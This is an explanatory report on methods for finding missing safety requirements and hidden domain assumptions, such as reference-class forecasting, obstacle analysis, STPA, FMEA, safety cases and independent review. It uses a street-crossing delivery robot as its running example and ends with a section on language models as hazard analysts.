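Planners of large projects usually skip the correction for individual guesses. They look at how far similar projects exceeded their budgets, decide what risk of an overrun they can accept, and add the corresponding percentage to the forecast. In 2004, consultants did this for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh that was forecast to cost £320 million. Past projects implied that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80 per cent chance. The tramway that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices.

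The method moved the forecast in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Plans changed during the project, and the consultants had warned that their figures were probably too low for a project at such an early stage. One project also can't show that an 80 per cent limit is wrong, because one project in five should exceed it. But this case does show that a forecast can be very wrong even after forecasters add a percentage based on past cases.

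In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference-class forecasting with common project-management methods, using data from real projects. Reference-class forecasting gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time. Emmons and colleagues report that the method seems to have made British transport planners more mindful of optimism, but they do not claim that it made them more accurate.

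### Which cases are similar to a new kind of system?

People can disagree about which past cases belong in the class, and the choice can determine whether a requirement appears adequate. If the robot company used only narrow residential streets, the average speed might be 14.5 metres per second instead of 17. The corrected forecast would then be 14.3, a car would travel 57 metres, and the 60-metre rule would appear adequate. A manager who wanted to keep the rule could choose the residential streets for that reason. The choice matters less if the company plans for the upper end of the range. With the same spread as before, the residential streets would require a gap of about 69 metres and the wider class about 75, so 60 metres would be too short either way.

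Forecasting from past cases is harder when nothing like the whole system exists. A team designing the first robotaxi could compare it with new car models, lifts without attendants or automated trains, and get a different forecast from each. But new systems contain familiar parts. Uber's test car was new in 2018, but people had monitored automated equipment before. Boeing could have looked up how often angle-of-attack sensors fail. It would have had more trouble finding past cases of pilots facing MCAS and several misleading alarms at once, so predicting how they would respond needed a simulator test instead.

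A reference class can also go out of date. Todd's forecasts of AI progress gave weight to an older, slower trend, and some were much too low. Traffic speeds measured before the robots arrive may likewise become inaccurate once drivers adapt to the robots.

### Widening a range by past errors

A team that can't agree on which projects are similar can at least use its own record to adjust its ranges. In the stopping-distance example, the team's "90 per cent" ranges have contained the true value only 60 per cent of the time. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges should be about 1.95 times as wide. The range of 20 to 30 metres then becomes about 15 to 35, which includes the design limit of 32.5.

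This correction needs a long record. If six of ten past ranges contained the true value, the team's real success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, which leaves the right multiplier uncertain too. The record must also come from similar predictions, since a team's errors in predicting work hours are a poor guide to its errors in predicting braking distance.

Engineers may also resist the wider range. In a 2004 experiment, Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken asked 19 teams to estimate the minimum and maximum effort for the same software project, and told nine of them to use the errors in their earlier estimates. Software professionals seemed willing to adjust their minimum for past errors but much less willing to adjust their maximum. For a stopping distance, the maximum is the figure that matters. A company could avoid this problem by having someone other than the engineers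 calculate the range from the record.

### A checklist for aerospace risks

Emmons and colleagues turned several of these ideas into an 11-question checklist for managers of aerospace projects. Managers use it to check whether there are comparable projects, whether anyone outside the team has helped identify risks, and whether the list of risks covers the project's whole life. Other questions are about risks outside the manager's control and unlikely but very serious events. Emmons and colleagues also recommend a premortem when the team decides whether its list of risks still needs adjusting.

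To validate the checklist, the researchers surveyed 17 practitioners, most of whom had at least 25 years in the industry. Ten rated it at least moderately effective, and sixteen said the same of bringing in outside views. Only five thought their own past projects had identified risks at least moderately well across the whole life cycle. The survey shows that experienced practitioners see a problem and find the remedy plausible, but it can't show that the checklist works, because nobody compared projects that used it with projects that didn't.

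### Which methods have the best evidence?

The table ranks the methods by how well researchers have tested them, not by how large their effects are.

| Method | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training with practice and feedback | Dozens of randomised trials, and one unannounced test on a different kind of decision | Small average effect; mostly students |
| Reference-class forecasting | Comparisons with the actual costs and durations of projects | Depends on finding similar cases |
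| Considering the opposite or the unknowns | Controlled experiments with clear effects | Prices and general-knowledge questions |
| Premortem | A student experiment and field exercises with cadets | Little evidence from long projects |
| Widening ranges by past errors | Sound arithmetic if the record is good | Professionals resist raising the maximum |
| Aerospace risk checklist | The opinions of 17 practitioners | No test of results |
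| A presentation about biases alone | No benefit in a pilot with two teams | Too small to settle the question |

None of these studies tested whether engineers wrote better requirements. The workshop for architects was the closest in subject, but it measured how people argued about designs. Reference-class forecasting is the most directly useful method, because many domain assumptions are numbers that someone has measured elsewhere. However, it can correct an assumed speed of 13.4 metres per second only if the team has realised that its rule depends on how fast cars travel.

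## Which analysis methods find missing requirements?

Some methods change the procedure engineers follow without trying to change the engineers themselves. They require a team to go through a design piece by piece and ask how each piece could lead to harm. In a premortem, the team asks a similar question about a whole project, but has no guidance on where to look.

### Obstacle analysis

First drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal, according to van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. Their method, obstacle analysis, searches for conditions that would stop a goal from being met. A condition $O$ is an obstacle to a goal $G$ if

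$$\{O, Dom\} \models \neg G \quad \text{and} \quad \{O, Dom\} \not\models \text{false}$$

Here $Dom$ is the set of facts about the world that the engineers have written down. The left-hand formula means $G$ fails if $O$ occurs. The right-hand formula means $O$ doesn't contradict those facts, so it could occur.

Engineers split a goal into parts until a single program, device or person can be responsible for each one. The parts assigned to the software go into the specification, and the rest are domain assumptions. They then negate each part and work backwards through the known facts to find what could make the negation true. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* describes the whole process as identifying, assessing and resolving the conditions that could obstruct a goal.

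For the delivery robot, the goal is that no vehicle strikes it while it crosses. The software must set off only when no vehicle is within 60 metres. Meeting the goal also depends on drivers, because the engineers are assuming, perhaps without having written it down, that a vehicle more than 60 metres away won't reach the robot's path in the 4 seconds the robot needs to cross.

The negation of this statement is "a vehicle more than 60 metres away reaches the path while the robot is still in the road". A vehicle at distance $d$ and speed $v$ arrives after $d/v$ seconds, so this happens whenever $d/v$ is shorter than the crossing time. Either a fast car or a slow robot can cause it. The team therefore finds its assumption about car speed by first stating what has to be true of drivers and then negating it.

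The same exercise reveals another gap in the rule, which as written would never let the robot cross a street with parked cars. The engineers would probably exempt parked cars, but then one of them could pull out while the robot is crossing.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier list several ways to resolve an obstacle. For the speeding car, each one depends on an assumption of its own.

| Way to resolve it | Change to the robot | New assumption |
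|---|---|---|
| Substitute a different goal | Set off only if the nearest car needs more than 5 seconds to arrive | The sensors measure speed correctly, and drivers don't accelerate |
| Make someone else responsible | A remote operator decides when to cross | The operator answers quickly and judges speeds well |
| Change the domain | Cross only at traffic lights | Drivers stop at red |
| Limit the harm | Turn back to the kerb if a car approaches too fast | The robot detects the car early enough |

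The five-second rule would require a gap of 67 metres from a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second and 100 metres from one travelling at 20. The rule would then need its own round of analysis. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method repeats the analysis and can stop when the remaining obstacles are acceptable. They recommend an exhaustive search for obstacles to safety goals and advise against choosing a fix too early, because an obstacle may later turn out to threaten other goals.

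Their paper also gives a condition for a complete list of obstacles:

$$\{\neg O_1, \ldots, \neg O_n, Dom\} \models G$$

If none of the listed obstacles occurs, the goal must be met, but this depends on what is in $Dom$. In an example based on a real incident, an airliner's software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning, on the assumption that they turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway. Engineers may know that wheels turn only if they are lowered, aren't blocked and aren't sliding on a film of water (aquaplaning), which gives three obstacles. The list is complete only if those conditions are enough to make the wheels turn, which can't be proved by logic alone. An engineer who has never heard of aquaplaning would find only the first two obstacles and see no sign that a third was missing.

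The main trial of the method was retrospective. London's computer system for dispatching ambulances failed in October and again in November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report, derived obstacles to them and compared these with what had gone wrong. One obstacle was that an ambulance takes an order meant for another, and many of the reported failures came from handling this case badly. The obstacles they derived covered the problems that had occurred and many that hadn't. Because some of the goals came from a report on the failures, the trial is stronger evidence that the method can organise known problems than that it would have predicted them.

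### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004, starts from commands instead of goals. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

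In STPA, a controller's stored picture of the thing it controls is called its process model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the lander's loss through a loop in which false feedback gave the software a wrong process model, which led to a command that was dangerous at that moment. The robot's designers could use STPA's four steps to search for such loops, as follows.

**Losses and hazards.** The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury, damage and an undelivered parcel. It then lists hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One hazard is that the robot doesn't keep a minimum separation from approaching vehicles. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the robot must keep that separation. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, because a long, detailed list makes omissions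 harder to see.

The team draws the **control structure**, a diagram showing who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The crossing program sends commands to the wheels, and the sensors send it the distance to each vehicle. A careful reader might already notice that there is no arrow for the vehicles' speeds.

To find unsafe control actions, the team asks when each command would be dangerous. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways a command can go wrong.

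| The command "start crossing" is | Danger for the robot |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The robot stays at the kerb and the parcel is late |
| Given when it shouldn't be | A vehicle will arrive before the robot has left the road |
| Given too early or too late | The gap was long enough when the program checked, but isn't when the wheels start to turn |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The robot halts in the middle of the road |

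**Causal scenarios.** The team asks why the program would start the robot when a vehicle will arrive too soon. One answer is that, in its process model, a road is clear when nothing is within 60 metres, and the program gets no feedback about vehicle speed that could correct this. The missing requirement is to provide that feedback.

Whether the team finds the assumption depends on how the third step is worded. An analyst who describes the danger by arrival time will find it, but one who copies "start when a vehicle is within 60 metres" from the specification will find faulty sensors and still treat a fast car at 70 metres as harmless. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts can't assume the specified functions are correct, but a warning in a handbook may not stop someone from copying a specification that is open beside them.

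The fourth step of STPA may be the hardest for beginners. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version, meant to help new users who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps in a set of scenarios. Either version of STPA, like obstacle analysis, can lead engineers to ask how fast cars travel, but someone still has to measure the speeds.

### Comparisons with older methods

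In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component, ask how it could fail and follow the effects through the system. For the robot, they would list a blind sensor or a jammed wheel. They could easily leave out the speeding driver, because nothing on the robot has failed in that case.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and far fewer resources. They developed and teach the method, and other researchers' results don't fully support the claim.

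Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, FMEA and fault trees. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, on a train's door control, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. Each group submitted one list of software safety requirements per task.

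| Method | Average share of all listed requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The three averages in the first column are all below half, and they add up to exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that the researchers added the lists together without removing duplicates. If so, the percentages measure only how long each list was compared with the others, and even a method that found every known requirement could score below half.

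The share of types a method finds, such as a missing input or a wrong output, is a better guide to what it misses. STPA found 70 per cent of the types that at least one method found, only slightly more than FMEA. In sessions limited to two hours, STPA users took 22 minutes longer than FMEA users but still listed about 10 per cent more requirements per minute. The experiment is modest evidence that STPA produces longer lists, because it had only three lists per method, all by students. It doesn't show how many of the extra requirements would prevent an accident.

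Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically, and compared the hazards it found with those from Sulaman's earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Both methods found 13 of the same hazards, so together they found 30 distinct ones. FMEA missed 30 per cent of these and STPA missed 27 per cent.

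The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analyses missed. FMEA found 13 of STPA's 22 hazards, or 59 per cent. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total would be

$$\frac{21 \times 22}{13} \approx 36$$

which leaves about six that neither method found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The figure is probably too low, because obvious hazards are easy for both methods to find and obscure ones are hard for both. It also depends on how the researchers grouped hazards, since some of the STPA ones were broader and matched two from the FMEA.

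Engineers can find a hazard with STPA and still misjudge its severity. One entry in the STPA rated a missing collision warning as negligible because the automatic brakes would prevent a crash if everything else worked. The rating hid a domain assumption that everything else would work, like Boeing's assumption that pilots would counter MCAS.

The study used each method once, on one system, so differences in the results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* evaluates STPA against functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail, and concludes that STPA is the better choice for software-intensive systems. But the results of Sulaman and colleagues support using two different methods more than replacing one with the other, because nine hazards would have been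 missed without STPA and eight without FMEA.

### Making unknown dangers known

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Such harm can come from sensors that can't cope with a situation, gaps in the specification, or foreseeable misuse. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers change the design or the operational design domain to make known hazardous scenarios safe, and they search for unknown ones so that they can make those safe too.

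For the robot's designers, a fast car at 70 metres is an unknown hazardous scenario. It becomes known once someone finds it through obstacle analysis or testing. Replacing the 60-metre rule with the five-second rule then removes the hazard, provided that the new rule's assumptions hold.

Nolte and colleagues apply the standard's terms to a hypothetical case in which an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car can't predict the movements of someone it can't detect. This limitation stems from a gap in the specification, which omits hidden areas that may contain pedestrians. The danger arises when a pedestrian is in such an area and the car is going too fast to stop.

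The paper then derives requirements from this finding. The car must respond to hidden road users as well as visible ones, and if its software uses machine learning, the training data must include labelled examples of hidden areas. Such a requirement would have applied to the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica.

A team can use the Good–Turing estimate to work out how often it will meet a new scenario, even though it can't count the unknown ones directly. Suppose the robots have made 2,000 crossings, and the team has sorted every unusual event into kinds, such as "cyclist on the wrong side". If ten kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next crossing brings a new kind is about 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 per cent. At 200 crossings a day, the team should expect about one new kind daily, so it is too early to expand.

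If there are still ten such kinds after 20,000 crossings, the chance has fallen to 0.05 per cent, or one new kind every ten days. The estimate assumes that the streets stay the same and that the robot records the event. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

### Writing down where a vehicle may drive and what it must do

Uber's operational design domain for Tempe didn't cover how the car should respond to pedestrians. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), of the self-driving company Torc Robotics, argue in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that design domains generally have this gap, because they state where a vehicle may operate but not what it must be able to do there.

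They fill the gap with a list of 21 behaviours, eight for highways, eight for cities and five for freight hubs. Each becomes testable when combined with conditions and a standard of performance. For example, "change lanes" is too vague to test until it becomes "change lanes in rain at 105 kilometres per hour, with a target gap of two seconds". Combining the behaviours with the conditions in the design domain produces test scenarios systematically. With three kinds of weather and two of lighting, the 21 behaviours would give 126 combinations, even without varying the traffic.

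A table like this makes empty cells easy to find, but not missing rows. The 21 behaviours have no separate entry for a stopped school bus or a flooded road, both of which Waymo's cars have handled badly, and the list includes responding to emergency vehicles only on highways. Shinde and colleagues describe the list as illustrative and incomplete, so these omissions aren't mistakes. But they show why a company would have to compare such a list with accident reports, traffic law and other people's lists before using it to claim that its tests cover everything.

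Written behaviours are more useful if engineers can trace each one in both directions. Nolte and colleagues want a chain that runs from laws and stakeholders' needs, through the design domain and the required behaviour, to the requirements for each component. For the robot, the chain would link the 60-metre rule to the assumed car speed. If a later roadside survey shows faster traffic, an engineer can follow the link to the rule that needs changing. Ariane 5 had no such link between the velocity software and the new rocket's trajectory.

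Engineers can also derive the limits of the design domain from hazards. In the automated-parking study by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, fault trees connect the hazard of hitting a pedestrian to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. A program then adjusts the limits for these conditions using results from simulated drives. Some of the limits look odd. For example, with the units given in the paper, one pair of rules would accept fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is 2,615 metres or less, and reject it when visibility is better. Such patterns probably come from the particular simulation runs, so an engineer should check that learned limits make physical sense before anyone relies on them.

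### Safety cases

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Engineers state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) reports that international rules now require such an argument before regulators approve an automated vehicle.

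A structured argument has to spell out why the evidence supports the claim, which can expose an assumption that would go unnoticed in test reports. Engineers in the car industry commonly write this argument, the safety case, at the end of development, according to Loba and colleagues. They then tend to build it around the evidence they already have, a bias that Loba and colleagues link to severe incidents in aviation. The researchers propose that engineers start the argument in the first design phase and revise it with the system, so that missing evidence can still change the design. They illustrate this process with an example but don't test whether it leads to safer vehicles.

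The same paper gives avoiding liability as a key reason for having a safety case. That may be realistic, but it also gives a company an incentive to write a document that will persuade a court, which isn't the same as looking for reasons the vehicle might be dangerous.

Nancy Leveson made a similar objection to safety cases in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that confirmation bias will lead them to discount evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis does. Leveson has her own method to promote, but her objection is consistent with experiments in which software testers mostly chose tests that the program should pass.

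It also fits the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that they had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

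### Attacking each claim

Supporters of safety cases reply that engineers can build the search for contrary evidence into the argument. They attach doubts, called defeaters, to each claim and accept the claim only once every doubt has been answered. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University distinguished doubts about the claim, about the evidence, and about the inference from the evidence to the claim.

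Suppose the robot's safety case includes the claim that no vehicle will reach the robot while it is crossing, and the evidence is a million simulated crossings without a collision.

| What the doubt is about | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | A car 70 metres away at 20 metres per second arrives in 3.5 seconds |
| The evidence | The simulator may not record light collisions |
| The step from evidence to claim | Every simulated car drives at 13.4 metres per second, so the runs don't cover speeding |

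A doubt about the claim is much like an obstacle to a goal, so a team that has done obstacle analysis has already listed some of its doubts. Asking whether the evidence supports the claim goes beyond that analysis, because it would have exposed the simulation's weakness even if nobody had thought of a particular speeding car.

Defeaters address Leveson's objection only if they are serious. A team under pressure could fill the table with weak doubts and dismiss them all, and the safety case would then look more thorough than it is. This is a good reason to have someone outside the team write the defeaters.

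### Independent review

A 1992 experiment by Michael Schneider, Johnny Martin and Wei-Tek Tsai gives direct evidence that extra reviewers help. They planted a known number of faults in a requirements document and had nine teams inspect it separately. Individual teams found relatively few of the faults, but their combined lists contained many more. The overlap of only 13 hazards between FMEA and STPA also suggests that a second analysis finds problems the first one misses.

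Adding reviewers helps more when they overlook different faults. If each reviewer independently finds 40 per cent of the faults, three of them together find about 78 per cent. But if all three overlook the same half, they can't find more than 50 per cent, however carefully they read. Adding reviewers from another company or profession may therefore help more than adding colleagues from the same team.

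A formally independent reviewer may still not check the work properly. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser had supported the safety case without doing so. Reviewers also have to be able to find the assumptions, which was very hard on Ariane 5. A company could give them a short list of domain assumptions with the source of each. It could also ask them to write their own list of hazards before they read the team's, because the fault-tree experiments suggest that people find it harder to notice omissions when a list looks complete.

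### Language models as a second analyst

Language models can produce a list of hazards in minutes, so an extra analysis takes little time. In 2023, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber used ChatGPT to suggest causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and judged that such models might be useful to human analysts. In a study first published that year, Yi Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. Its answers weren't reliable enough without human involvement, but the results could be better than those of human experts when the researchers carefully divided the work between person and model.

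Models have improved a lot since 2023, so these studies probably understate what a current one can do. They are more useful for deciding what a company should measure. A long list of plausible hazards is weak evidence that the model helps, because many may already be on the engineers' list. The company could mix the model's hazards with the engineers', hide which list each came from, and ask outside experts which are real and which matter. The most important measures are how many serious hazards the model adds and how many of the engineers' serious hazards it misses.

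The results also depend on the model's instructions. If the model is given only the robot's specification, its answer may rely on the 60 metres without checking it, as an analyst's might. An engineer could instead describe the street and the robot, leave out the rule, and ask what would have to be true for a crossing to be safe. If the answer mentions the speed of approaching cars, the team would know to check what the rule assumes about speed.
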